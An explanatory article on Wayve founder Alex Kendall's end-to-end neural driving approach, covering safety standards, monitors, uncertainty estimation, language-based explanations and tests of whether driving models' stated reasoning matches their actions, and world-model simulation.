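# Alex Kendall on showing that end-to-end neural driving systems are safe

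## Kendall's argument for a learned driver and the standards it must meet

Alex Kendall is a New Zealand engineer who co-founded and runs Wayve, a London company that makes software for self-driving cars. He started it in 2017, the year he finished a doctorate in deep learning at Cambridge. By July 2026 Wayve had raised $2.8 billion from investors including Nvidia, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan, according to *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Supervised public rides began in London that September through the ride-hailing company Uber (Wayve, 2026). *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Mercedes-Benz would use the software in production cars within two years. Private buyers are expected to get their first Wayve-equipped cars in 2027, according to the Ontario Teachers'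 Pension Plan's announcement of Wayve's latest funding.

These cars use end-to-end driving, in which one neural network, trained as a whole, turns sensor input into a planned motion. Engineers don't write rules for when the car should yield or how wide a gap it needs, which makes it hard to show that the car is safe. In a November 2025 Sequoia Capital podcast, *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall recalled hundreds of meetings in which people from the industry told him the approach was unsafe and impossible to interpret.

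### One network in place of a chain of modules

The older design, which Wayve calls AV1.0, is a chain of separately built modules. Perception software labels what the sensors pick up, such as a car, a cyclist or a traffic light. Localisation places the vehicle on a detailed map made in advance. Prediction estimates where each labelled object will go, planning chooses a manoeuvre and a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Engineers design the interfaces between these modules by hand and write much of the planner as rules.

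Kendall and three Wayve colleagues argued against this design in a short paper, *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke, E and colleagues, 2021). They considered most of the modules good enough already and saw the problems in prediction, planning and the hand-made interfaces. A fixed list of categories works badly for a pedestrian walking a bicycle. Other drivers react to what the car does, so a prediction module that works separately from the planner will always have some error. The behaviour planner is in effect an expert system, a large set of hand-written rules, and such systems tend to fail in situations their authors did not foresee.

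Their alternative, AV2.0, is a network that learns from driving data how the car should move, given a route. They proposed leaving the steering and brakes to conventional control software, which already follows a planned path well. Kendall has since told Sequoia Capital that it was perhaps unfair to draw the contrast with older systems so simply, because every serious developer now uses deep learning somewhere. He said the older systems are distinguished by their hand-made interfaces and maps. Tesla has also switched to end-to-end driving, and Kendall told Fortune (2025) that Elon Musk's change of mind was "gratifying".

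Somebody has to make a safety case for the car, no matter who builds it. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from a broad claim, such as that the car is acceptably safe on London streets below 30 miles per hour with a trained person at the wheel. Its writers split that claim into narrower ones until each rests on something a sceptic can inspect, such as a test result, an analysis or a driving record. The stated use includes the operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to work.

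### A missed cyclist under two standards

Two international standards govern most of what carmakers put into such a case. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, listing what could go wrong and in which situations. They then rate each combination by how severe the injury would be, how often the situation occurs and how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm. These ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the most demanding.

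Suppose a car turns left across the path of a cyclist riding straight on. The cyclist could die, a city car meets this situation on most trips, and without a driver watching, nobody can correct the mistake. The situation therefore gets the top rating on all three scales, which gives level D. With an attentive driver, an engineer might fairly lower the last rating by one step, which gives level C.

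The engineers derive a safety goal from that rating, in this case that the car must yield to cyclists going straight on. From the goal they derive requirements for the system, then for its software, then for single units of code, the smallest pieces that a tester can run alone. They link every requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it, so that an auditor can trace the links in either direction. This works fairly well in a modular car. If the car fails to yield, the engineers replay the log and find that the perception module missed the bicycle, the prediction module predicted that the rider would turn too, or the planner accepted too small a gap. They repair that unit and rerun its tests.

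A neural network has no separate unit for handling cyclists; its yielding to them depends on a great many numerical weights that also shape everything else it does. The usual measures of thorough testing also lose their meaning. Testers of safety-critical software measure what share of a program's statements and branches their tests have run, but a network performs much the same multiplications on every image, so a test using a single picture of an empty road could reach close to 100 per cent coverage. Kendall himself told Sequoia Capital that it is naive to expect to build a complex intelligent machine and still be able to point to the one line of code behind an outcome.

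ISO 26262 is still useful for a car driven by a neural network. It deals well with malfunctions, such as a memory fault that alters a weight or a camera cable that comes loose. It is much less useful when the hardware works and the network runs exactly as trained, but the car still turns across a cyclist's path.

That case belongs to ISO 21448, known in the industry as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"). It covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system's abilities fall short of the situation. Engineers look for triggering conditions, the features of a scene that bring out a weakness. For the cyclist these might be low sun behind the rider, a parked van that hides half the bicycle, or a cargo bike unlike any in the training data. The standard divides scenarios into known and unknown, and into hazardous and non-hazardous. Engineers shrink the group of known hazardous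 scenarios by improving the system or by narrowing the operational design domain. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios by testing widely, and each one they find joins the known group. They may release the car when the evidence indicates that the remaining risk meets a criterion they set beforehand.

None of this depends on lines of code, so it suits a learned driver far better than tracing requirements to code does. Testers can put the network through ten thousand left turns beside cyclists and count the failures. The fit is still imperfect because nobody can list the unknown hazardous scenarios, so the claim that few remain rests on statistics and on how widely the testers searched.

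Newer documents deal with AI directly. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on setting safety requirements for an AI component, the quality of training and test data, the analysis of AI errors, the assurance argument and monitoring after release. It offers a framework more than a set of pass marks. As a Publicly Available Specification it is provisional, and ISO reviews it after three years and must convert or withdraw it after six at most. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, addresses automated driving systems as a whole. The American standard UL 4600 centres on the safety case and prescribes no particular technology. Wayve has worked on the data problem with academic engineers, who announced a joint framework for testing datasets in the University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025).

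Wayve's job advertisements suggest that its engineers work to both of the older standards. In one, on Remote First Jobs, the company asks for practical experience with ISO 26262 software and with identifying SOTIF triggering conditions. In another, Wayve's *System Safety Engineer*, the recruit is responsible for SOTIF acceptance criteria. The duties in a third, Wayve's *Safety Engineer*, include influencing industry working groups so that the company's way of demonstrating safety will comply with future standards. This may mean that its approach does not fit easily within the existing ones.

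### Three theses from 2021

Hawke and colleagues gave safety only half a page and conceded that this was too little for a full analysis. They argued that safety requirements pose no special obstacle to a learned driver and supported this with three theses, each with a single citation.

Their first argument was that the vehicle's safety depends on a whole architecture, of which the network is one part, and on engineering work in verification and validation. Established safety tools should therefore carry over with some adaptation. In *Tech Unheard Episode 6*, a 2025 Arm podcast, Kendall said the learning algorithms were probably less than 1 per cent of the work and called proving safety one of the harder challenges.

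In the cited paper, *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) saw significant challenges in certifying the algorithms that provide high-level autonomy. They proposed having a complex "actuator" do the driving while a simpler "monitor" checks it and can overrule it. Existing methods can certify the monitor, but they provide assurance about the network only to the extent that the monitor can catch its errors.

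Hawke and colleagues next argue that interpretable monitors, separate from the network, can identify and resolve specific failures. These methods could never drive the car in general, but they can "ensure that a vehicle will not cause harm in a very specific way". Elsewhere, Hawke and colleagues describe a simpler system that halts the car when the network is too uncertain to decide.

A simple monitor could use radar to check whether anything solid lies within braking distance on the planned path, and brake if so. It would prevent many collisions without any concept of a bicycle. But it would not react if the car cut in just ahead of a cyclist and forced the rider to brake hard, because the car's path would be clear throughout. To catch that, the monitor would have to predict what the cyclist will do, which requires some of the same learned abilities as the network it checks.

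For support the paper turns to psychology. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) wrote about mistakes in medicine and compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, which keep opening, closing and moving, and an accident usually needs the holes in many slices to line up. This is a good reason to have several layers, but it doesn't justify the word "ensure", since every layer has holes. It also leaves open how often the holes in a network and in its monitor would line up. The chance that both fail is the chance that the network fails multiplied by the chance that the monitor fails *given that the network has failed*. A second layer is therefore worth much less if it shares its sensors with the first. In an invented example, the network errs at one junction in 100,000 and the monitor misses one error in 1,000. If the two are independent, both fail once in 100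 million junctions. If instead low sun causes half of the network's errors, and the monitor misses half of those because it looks through the same camera, both fail about once in 400,000.

The paper's last thesis is that safety arguments that scale will use a large and changing body of empirical evidence, as medicine already does. The paper cites the US Food and Drug Administration's account of how drugs reach the market, part of which supports this thesis. In *Step 5*, on monitoring after approval, the FDA accepts that nobody can have complete information about a drug's safety when it goes on sale, and that the true picture develops over months and years. The agency reviews reports of problems and can add cautions.

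But a drug stays the same while the evidence about it grows. A manufacturer generally needs approval before changing the formulation or dosage strength, and the monitoring supplements clinical trials that the drug has already passed. Wayve revises its models from month to month, as Kendall told Sequoia Capital, so the miles that one version drove are only indirect evidence about the next. Generic drugs may be a better precedent, though the paper does not mention them. Their makers skip the clinical trials and show in a smaller study that the copy is equivalent to the original. If engineers could define equivalence between two versions of a driver, they could revalidate quickly. However, a generic has to match the original in strength and performance, while engineers retrain a network to make it behave differently. Hawke and colleagues called quick revalidation an open question.

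### Functionally safe, but without hard constraints

Kendall's fullest recent statement is in the Sequoia Capital interview of 18 November 2025. He said developers cannot simply add more data and hope that hallucinations go away. In his view, they need an architecture that remains end-to-end and data-driven but is also "functionally safe", and that allows them to build a robust "behavioral safety case". He named no standard, but ISO 26262 defines the term "functional safety", and a case about behaviour would naturally cover what a car does when nothing is broken, which is the subject of SOTIF. Matching his phrases to these standards is an interpretation, though Wayve's job advertisements make it a likely one.

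In the same interview he criticised people in the industry who accept end-to-end AI but want hard constraints or safety guarantees, or who would run a rules-based system beside a learned one. He said such hybrids can often get "the worst of both worlds" or just add cost and complexity. He did not explain how, but one possible reason is that a rule about lanes and cyclists needs software to label them, which brings back the hand-made interface that AV2.0 was supposed to remove. If the labels are wrong, the rule triggers braking needlessly or fails to trigger it when needed. Even with correct labels, the rule can still do harm. For example, if the network starts to cross the centre line to pass a double-parked van and the rule forbids it, the car can end up halfway out, in a position that neither system planned.

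Kendall's complaint about rules is hard to reconcile with the 2021 paper's thesis about redundant, interpretable methods. One could try by distinguishing rules that correct the network at every manoeuvre from rules that stop the car only after a defined failure. His complaint fits the first kind, and the paper proposed the second. But he also counted "safety guarantees" among the demands of people who, in his view, had some catching up to do, and a method that ensures a car will not cause a particular harm is effectively a safety guarantee. If his words are taken at face value, he has changed his position.

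His colleagues have shifted their position with him. The programme entry *Developing safe and scalable automated driving systems with end-to-end AI* (ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle Technology Conference, 2025) lists a May 2025 talk by Andrew English, a roboticist at Wayve, on how the company handles safety without traditional rules-based methods. Vijay Badrinarayanan, who co-signed the 2021 paper and is now Wayve's vice president of AI, said in the Claims Journal report that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in unforeseen situations, whereas human drivers stay safe because they grow cautious when they do not know what comes next. Reason's article, once used to support fixed layers of defence, can also support an adaptable driver, since it similarly observes that organisations with unusually few accidents treat people's ability to adapt as one of their main safeguards.

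According to the same Claims Journal report, Wayve's driving engine produces a safety map of the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths through it. If the network that plans the motion also produces the map, the map is a weak second layer of protection because, as in the low-sun example, the same error could affect both the map and the plan. ISO 26262 is best suited to components like a few lines of emergency-braking logic. Without that logic, the safety argument for the missed cyclist has to rest entirely on evidence about the network's behaviour.

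### Waymo's and Aurora's case for outside checks

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also trains its driving model end to end and has kept the checks. Its December 2025 article *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a model whose parts exchange learned numerical representations, and which also produces structured representations of objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Other software can check these structured outputs while the car is driving, and a separate onboard layer verifies each trajectory the model proposes. If the model represents the cyclist as an object with a position and a speed, that layer can calculate whether the planned turn crosses the cyclist's path.

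Waymo had driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver by then, with less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This record counts against the view that hybrids combine the worst of both approaches, but it does not show how much the checking layer contributes, since the cars also carry lidar and use detailed maps. The layer also relies partly on information from the model it checks, so it may miss a cyclist whom the model never detects. Even so, Waymo told Reuters in 2026 that end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale".

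Chris Urmson, who heads the self-driving truck company Aurora, conceded in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (2024) that no simple set of logical statements can describe a good lane change, and that this is work for AI. But he argued that a pure end-to-end network that imitates people will also learn to roll through stop signs. He expects its developers to patch the output with code, then patch the next fault, in a game of "whack-a-mole" that ends with software nobody can maintain. He predicted that systems sold as end-to-end would not be so in practice. Aurora instead encodes the firm rules of the road, such as stopping at red lights, as "invariants" from the outset and learns the rest from expert drivers. A later post, Aurora's *AI Transparency*, adds that a transparent system is more efficient to verify. Urmson named no rival, though FreightWaves listed Wayve among the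 companies pursuing the approach he criticized.

Urmson and Kendall both think that adding rules to a finished network makes a bad system, but they disagree about the remedy. Aurora's is strongest where the law is clear and the facts are easy to establish. An invariant about red lights helps only if the car has detected the light and correctly matched it to its own lane. Hawke and colleagues gave a light matched to the wrong vehicle as an example of a failure that engineers need to diagnose. The rule about yielding to a cyclist is simple to state but harder to encode, because the car has to predict whether its turn will cut the rider off.

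Outside specialists have not taken a side. Siddartha Khastgir, professor of safe autonomy at Warwick, told Reuters that end-to-end models should be quicker to develop and deploy, but would not call either technology safer. Phil Koopman, whose 2016 paper with Wagner supplied the idea of the monitor, thinks Wayve's way of handling unusual situations is one of several that may succeed. He expects safe driverless deployment across the United States to take at least another decade. Nissan plans to sell a van with Wayve's system in Japan by March 2028. Its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called the system the "most advanced" but admitted in the Claims Journal report that it is difficult to see how it makes decisions.

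## Evidence from inside the network: uncertainty and interpretability

Kendall had already worked on the difficulty Akashi describes in his research at Cambridge. In 2017 he co-wrote two papers proposing that a car's software should attach a measure of confidence to what it perceives. In one of them, he and his co-authors also proposed that passengers and engineers should be able to ask why the car acted as it did. A safety case could include both the confidence measures and the explanations as evidence about the network itself, alongside evidence about how the car behaves.

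### The missed indicator light

*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017), on which Kendall was third of seven authors, examines how errors travel along a chain of modules. Its main example is a junction where an oncoming car is about to turn across the self-driving car's path. The perception module detects the car but misses its flashing indicator and its position in the turning lane. If it passes on a hard label, in effect "not turning", the prediction module receives no sign that the car may turn, and the cars collide.

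In the second version, perception makes the same mistake but passes on probabilities. Suppose it gives a 20 per cent chance (an invented figure) that the indicator is flashing. The prediction module can then estimate the chance that the other car will cross, and the decision module can weigh that against the disadvantage of slowing down. If a crash is a thousand times as bad as a needless slowdown, slowing down is worthwhile whenever it reduces the chance of a crash by more than 0.1 percentage points.

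The example is hypothetical, and it works only if the probabilities are sensible. If the perception module had given the indicator a 0.01 per cent chance, the car would have driven on as before. McAllister and colleagues therefore wanted tests of the probabilities themselves. One test is calibration, which means that about 80 per cent of the events given an 80 per cent chance by a module should happen. Another uses the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what happened, which penalises confident mistakes. The penalty is 1.6 points when the event that happened was rated at 20 per cent, and 9.2 points when it was rated at 0.01 per cent.

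They also wanted to judge each component by its effect on crashes, comfort and journey efficiency, because a better perception score is of little use if it doesn't improve the car's driving. Minimising collisions alone would be an inadequate target, because a car could meet it by never moving.

Several problems remained unsolved. They knew of no work on how a prediction module should handle uncertainty about whether an object exists, and passing many samples from one module to the next was too slow for a moving car. Existing approximations could underestimate the uncertainty, and engineers had no reliable way to tell when they were using the wrong kind of model.

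The paper favoured training all the components jointly but kept them as distinct stages. It argued that calibration matters most between these stages, because the final control output is a single decision. AV2.0 removes the hand-made interfaces where engineers would have measured that calibration. Kendall (2017) concluded, in conference slides with the same title as the paper, that deep learning is not enough for safe autonomous vehicles and that they need Bayesian deep learning, in which a network has a range of plausible weights instead of one fixed set.

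### Separating noise from ignorance

In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), Kendall and Gal distinguished aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. An over-exposed image causes the first kind, and an object missing from the training data causes the second.

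To capture aleatoric uncertainty, the network predicts two numbers for each pixel: an estimate ŷ, such as the distance to the surface shown there, and a variance σ². If y is the true distance, training minimises the average over all pixels of

(y − ŷ)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ²

The first term lets the network reduce the penalty for an error by predicting a large variance, and the second charges it for doing so. If the estimate is 4 metres out, a predicted variance of 1 gives a loss of 8, a variance of 16 gives about 1.9, and a variance of 400 gives about 3. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, here 16, so the network learns to predict how wrong it is likely to be without anyone labelling images as difficult. (In the experiments Kendall and Gal used a version based on absolute error, which they had found to work better for vision.)

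For epistemic uncertainty they used dropout, a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units. They left it on after training and ran each image through the network 50 times with different units off. Each pass stands in for one of the many networks that would fit the training data. If the passes agree, the data have settled the answer. The total variance is then

Var(y) ≈ [mean of ŷ² − (mean of ŷ)²] + mean of σ²

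The part in square brackets is the epistemic variance, which measures how much the passes differ, and the rest is the aleatoric variance. Suppose four passes put an ordinary bicycle at 18, 22, 19 and 21 metres, with an average predicted variance of 4. The mean is 20 metres, the epistemic part is 2.5 and the total is 6.5, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.5 metres. For an unfamiliar cargo bike, the passes give 12, 28, 16 and 24 metres. The mean is again 20, so a planner that received only the mean would treat the two bicycles alike. The aleatoric part is still 4, but the epistemic part is now 40, which raises the standard deviation to 6.6 metres.

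Kendall and Gal then checked whether the two quantities behave as their names suggest. They trained networks on outdoor images, either to estimate depth (the Make3D dataset) or to label each pixel as road, car and so on (CamVid). They tested the networks on similar images and on images of indoor rooms (NYUv2). The figures below are averages over all pixels, and the two tasks use different units.

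| Task | Training data | Test data | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 7.73 | 0.506 |
| Depth | All of Make3D | Make3D | 2.78 | 0.485 |
| Depth | All of Make3D | Indoor rooms | 4.87 | 0.461 |
| Labelling | Quarter of CamVid | CamVid | 1.96 | 0.106 |
| Labelling | All of CamVid | CamVid | 1.36 | 0.111 |
| Labelling | All of CamVid | Indoor rooms | 11.8 | 0.264 |

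In the depth task, epistemic uncertainty fell by almost two-thirds with four times the training data and rose by 75 per cent on indoor rooms, while aleatoric uncertainty barely changed. In the labelling task, epistemic uncertainty rose almost ninefold indoors, but aleatoric uncertainty also more than doubled, even though Kendall and Gal concluded that it does not increase on unfamiliar data. Telling a street from a living room is also an easy test, because the unfamiliar things that matter to a driver, such as a cargo bike in ordinary traffic, differ much less from the training data than a living room does.

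Speed was also a problem for estimating epistemic uncertainty. Kendall and Gal's network took 150 milliseconds per image, and running 50 passes could make it 50 times slower. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 100 metres in those 7.5 seconds. They left real-time epistemic uncertainty to future research.

### When the network should give up control

By 2021 Hawke and colleagues had made the idea, which they called "safety under uncertainty", one of their "grand challenges" for learned driving. They expected the fallback system, which stops the car when the network is unsure, to support a safety case. Kendall similarly told MPs that if the map is wrong or communication fails, the car should either carry on by itself or recognise that it cannot and pull over (House of Commons Transport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2022).

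The handover's contribution depends on how many of the network's errors come with high uncertainty, and on how often uncertainty is high when nothing is wrong. The network in the earlier example errs at one junction in 100,000, or about ten times in a million. If the uncertainty estimate flags nine errors in ten and raises a false alarm at one junction in 1,000, then over a million junctions the handover catches nine of the ten errors and stops the car needlessly about 1,000 times. Some of those stops will be in live traffic, where a stationary car is a hazard. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but lets more errors through. The safety case would need both rates, measured on the roads where the car will drive.

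In 2025 Kendall told Sequoia Capital that Wayve's cars slow down in London fog and edge forward at blind turns until they can see. He credited this caution to training the model to predict how a scene will develop. Testers can observe the caution in how the car drives, but a separate safety system cannot act on it unless the network also outputs a measure of its uncertainty.

### Confident mistakes and a disputed distinction

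Both 2017 papers mention the first fatal crash of a car with an assisted driving system, in May 2016, when the perception software mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. Kendall and Gal wrote that real-time Bayesian tools could have averted it. Those tools would have helped only if the network's uncertainty had been high for that image, which Kendall and Gal did not test. A handover triggered by high uncertainty cannot prevent errors when the network's uncertainty is low.

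Dropout has a known weakness in that it can underestimate uncertainty for unfamiliar inputs that lie between familiar ones. This is easiest to see in a network with a single hidden layer of ReLUs, standard units whose output is zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line. With dropout on that layer, each unit adds to the variance in proportion to the square of its output. The graph of that square against the input never bulges upwards, and the same is true of a sum of such squares. The variance between two familiar inputs therefore cannot exceed the larger of the variances at those inputs. Suppose a network uses speed to assess road users and was trained on pedestrians at 5 kilometres per hour and motorcycles at 50. If its uncertainty is low for both, it must also be low for an electric scooter at 20, even if the training data contain no scooters. The proof does not cover deeper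 networks, but the method does not guarantee that they do better.

Other critics attack the distinction itself. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), from Oxford, calls the usual account incoherent because it uses each term for several different quantities. "Aleatoric" has meant the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, and the average spread of the model's own predictions. None of these necessarily equals the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited further data, which is what an engineer wants to know. The paper cites Kendall and Gal's experiment with different training sets as a source of misleading implications.

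The term "epistemic" is no clearer. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a case where only two models remain possible and each is certain of a different answer. At the junction, one model would be sure that the oncoming car will turn and the other that it will not. Epistemic uncertainty is then very high if it means disagreement between the models, as in Kendall and Gal's formula, but close to zero if it is measured by how many models are still plausible.

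Stopping the car requires only a trustworthy estimate of total uncertainty. The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters more when engineers decide what to do afterwards. High epistemic uncertainty is a reason to collect more data, while high aleatoric uncertainty is a reason to fit a better sensor or exclude low sun from the operational design domain. If the split is unreliable, engineers may spend months collecting images that do not help.

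The Oxford paper proposes starting from the decision instead, and measuring uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. Doubt about an indicator light then matters only to the extent that it affects whether to slow down, which is close to what McAllister and colleagues wanted from their decision module. But the expected loss is calculated from the model's own beliefs, which the paper warns may not match reality, so evidence from inside the network still needs to be checked against real outcomes.

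### From readable outputs to conversation

Engineers could use uncertainty estimates to judge when to distrust the network, but not to learn why it acted. McAllister and colleagues imagined a car explaining to a passenger that it had suddenly moved left to give a cyclist more space. They also wanted explanations for engineers validating the car against safety standards, and for insurers and courts after a crash. For end-to-end systems, they proposed adding auxiliary outputs that people can read, such as a depth map, labelled pixels or a forecast of how others will move. If the cyclist is missing from all of these, engineers can start by checking whether the network detected the cyclist at all. Even when the cyclist does appear, the planned path may not depend on that information, so engineers know only that it reached the network.

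In 2021, Hawke and colleagues wanted to isolate the causes of a network's decision, and wrote that this "will enable verification". They contrasted a traffic light that the network matches to the wrong vehicle with one that bad weather hides. Under SOTIF, bad weather is a triggering condition that engineers can test for or exclude. But any amount of testing in the rain could miss a fault in how the network matches lights to vehicles.

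Paul Newman, an Oxford professor and founder of the self-driving software company Oxbotica, gave evidence alongside Kendall to the House of Commons Transport Committee in October 2022. "Explainability has to be a foundation of being able to be trustworthy," he said. He wanted an independent third party to have access to the data and to continual explanations of the vehicles' behaviour. That party could then point to a near miss and require the company to prove that it had fixed the cause.

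Kendall emphasized performance. He expected trust to grow as the technology performed well, and promised that Wayve would never deploy a car less safe than a careful and competent human driver. When an MP asked how such cars would replace human judgement, he described a Wayve car that had slowed down and let a parked bus pull out after the bus driver put an arm out and waved. Newman replied that the decision must also be explainable, so that after an incident investigators can establish the reasons and correct them. The two agreed on most other points. Newman also expected to rely on statistics, but a good driving record alone would not satisfy his demand for explanations.

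In September 2023, Wayve introduced LINGO-1, a model that comments on driving scenes and answers questions about them. According to The Decoder, it learned from images, driving actions and spoken commentary that Wayve's drivers recorded around London. Kendall told Prakash (2023), in *Microsoft-backed self-driving car startup Wayve might finally have an answer*, that the model was about 60 per cent as accurate as humans. He said this figure had doubled in a month, but that the model was "not perfect".

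*LingoQA*, a later paper by Marcu, Chen, Kendall and colleagues, presented a test with 28,000 short driving videos. People answered 96.6 per cent of its questions truthfully, and OpenAI's GPT-4V answered 59.6 per cent truthfully. GPT-4V's score is unrelated to LINGO-1's similar one.

Scores like these measure whether an answer is true of the scene, not whether it gives the reason for the car's action. In *Robot car talk*, its press release for LINGO-1, Wayve promised insight into the factors behind driving decisions but also called the model an "open-loop driving commentator", meaning that it did not control the car. A passenger can likewise say truthfully that there is a cyclist ahead without knowing whether the driver has noticed. LINGO-2, by contrast, produced both a driving path and a commentary. Wayve tested it in simulation and on public roads and called the result a "strong initial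 signal", as Automotive World reported.

By 2025 Kendall was calling the demand for full causal tracing naive. He told Sequoia Capital that there were now good tools for understanding how these networks reason, and he imagined regulators or engineers diagnosing the system's behaviour by asking it questions in words. This resembles Newman's third party, but adds conversation to the data. Wayve's language demonstrations then ran on computers outside the car, though Kendall expected them to run on board in the next generation of vehicles.

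### Whether the words explain the driving

Questioning a driving model helps a regulator only if its answers reflect what caused its actions. *SimLingo* (2025), which came partly out of an internship at Wayve, warns that a model's answers may not match its behaviour unless training ties language to action, and proposes a way to do this.

Most tests of other driving models that produce both words and a path have been discouraging. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 50,000 driving samples, withholding different kinds of information. Removing the written reasoning barely changed the quality of the planned paths, while removing the car's recent motion and its route made them much worse. One model with neither cameras nor reasoning planned as well as the full version, or better. Song and colleagues suggest that the reasoning is a by-product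 of training. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a test that inserted contradictory rationales for the same scene, from emergency braking to hard acceleration. The paths were nearly identical as long as the model had camera images or the car's recent motion.

The most careful comparison is by Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They took four models, none of them Wayve's, and edited each model's reasoning before the model produced a path. To control for sensitivity to wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. They expressed the remaining effect as a percentage of the change caused by blanking the cameras. In AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the reasoning or replacing it with filler had an average effect of about 16 per cent, but changing its meaning had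 an effect of only 3 per cent. Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to changes in meaning, at 14 to 19 per cent.

It can be safer if the words have little effect on the car's path, because a sentence that wrongly describes the road as clear is then less likely to make the car drive at a pedestrian. But the less the words affect the path, the less a regulator learns from reading them.

Agreement between a model's stated reasoning and its path also doesn't show that the reasoning caused the path. When AutoVLA's reasoning named a direction, left or right, the path went that way in 187 of 202 scenes, yet rewriting the reasoning hardly changed the path. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched its stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes, slightly worse than chance. That figure may slightly understate the agreement, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended, so a small move to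 the left on a road that bends right could count as a contradiction.

They also erased objects from the camera images and ran three of the models again. The new explanations no longer mentioned the missing object, which is encouraging, but the new paths did not always match those explanations. Engineers could apply the same test to Kendall's story about the bus. If they erased the driver's arm from the recording and the car still slowed down, the wave was not needed to make it slow, whatever explanation the model gave.

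## Evidence from simulation and world models

Erasing a bus driver's arm from a recording changes one detail of a real event. For a safety case, engineers also need to know what the car would do in situations its fleet has rarely or never met, so they need a simulator that can produce new scenes.

### One tree crash in 836 million miles

Wayve used American crash figures to make this point when it launched its simulator GAIA-2 in March 2025. The company's release, carried by Automotive World as *Wayve unveils GAIA-2*, says that a crash happens about once every 535,000 miles and that 0.064 per cent of crashes involve a tree. Dividing the first figure by the second gives one tree crash in roughly 836 million miles. A hundred cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would take 167 years to cover that distance, and one crash would still be far too few for statistical proof.

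The calculation overstates the difficulty somewhat. Testers need the situation that can lead to the crash, such as a swerve on a wet bend, which is more common than the crash itself because most cars that swerve miss the tree. But they can't stage such a swerve in live traffic, and a test track lacks the surrounding traffic. In a simulator they can repeat it a thousand times and vary the speed, the grip and the position of the tree. Waymo (2026), a competitor of Wayve, also uses a generative world model to prepare its cars for very rare scenes.

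To turn such tests into an estimate of risk, engineers also need to know how often each situation arises. If situation *i* occurs *fᵢ* times per mile and the car fails in a share *pᵢ* of cases, then

failures per mile = Σ *fᵢ* × *pᵢ*

The simulator supplies *p*, the chance that the car fails in a given situation, but *f*, how often that situation arises, has to come from real roads. If a situation arises once in 10,000 miles and the car fails one simulated attempt in 1,000, that gives one failure in 10 million miles. If the situation really arises every 2,000 miles, the car fails five times as often. The calculation also leaves out SOTIF's unknown hazardous scenarios.

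### From recorded video to a driving test

In the simplest simulated test, log replay, engineers show the driving network a recording and compare its plan with what the human driver did. The recording does not respond to the network's decisions. If the network drifts 10 centimetres to the left every second, each new frame still shows the road from where the human drove, so the error never grows. On a real road, the car would be a metre off course after ten seconds and perhaps in the cycle lane. A replay can also penalise a safe choice, such as waiting behind a cyclist whom the human driver overtook.

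In closed-loop simulation, the scene responds to what the driving system does. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, describes closed-loop evaluation as necessary to support claims that a world model is useful for driving. It also recommends reporting rare events separately, because average city driving is a weak test.

A generative world model can close the loop by producing the camera images itself. Russell, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *GAIA-2* how Wayve's model does this. An encoder first compresses recorded video, reducing 24 frames from one camera, about a second of driving, from some 31 million numbers to about 81,000.

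The engineers then set the car's speed and the curvature of its path. They can add other road users by drawing three-dimensional boxes, each with a position, direction, size and type. They choose the weather, time of day, lanes and state of the traffic lights from lists.

The model generates the next frames from random noise. During training it received mixtures of real footage and noise,

x_τ = τx + (1 − τ)ε

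where x is the compressed footage, ε is the noise, and τ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for pure footage. It learned to predict x − ε, which is the direction from the noise to the footage. To make a new scene, it starts from pure noise and moves in the predicted direction in 50 steps, with the chosen conditions influencing each one. A decoder turns the result into images for up to five cameras.

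In a closed-loop test, the engineers feed these images to the driving network, which plans a path. The speed and curvature of that path become the action for the next round, and the cycle repeats. At the end, a program scores the drive, for example by whether the car hit anything, how close it came to a collision and how hard it braked.

A driving network's score in simulation depends on how the simulated road users react. In one example, Russell and colleagues started from real video and commanded a sharp right turn into oncoming traffic, without specifying the speed. The generated car slowed down as it veered across, and the oncoming vehicle swerved out of its way. Real drivers sometimes swerve too, but if generated drivers do it more reliably, a network that drifts over the centre line will score better than it should.

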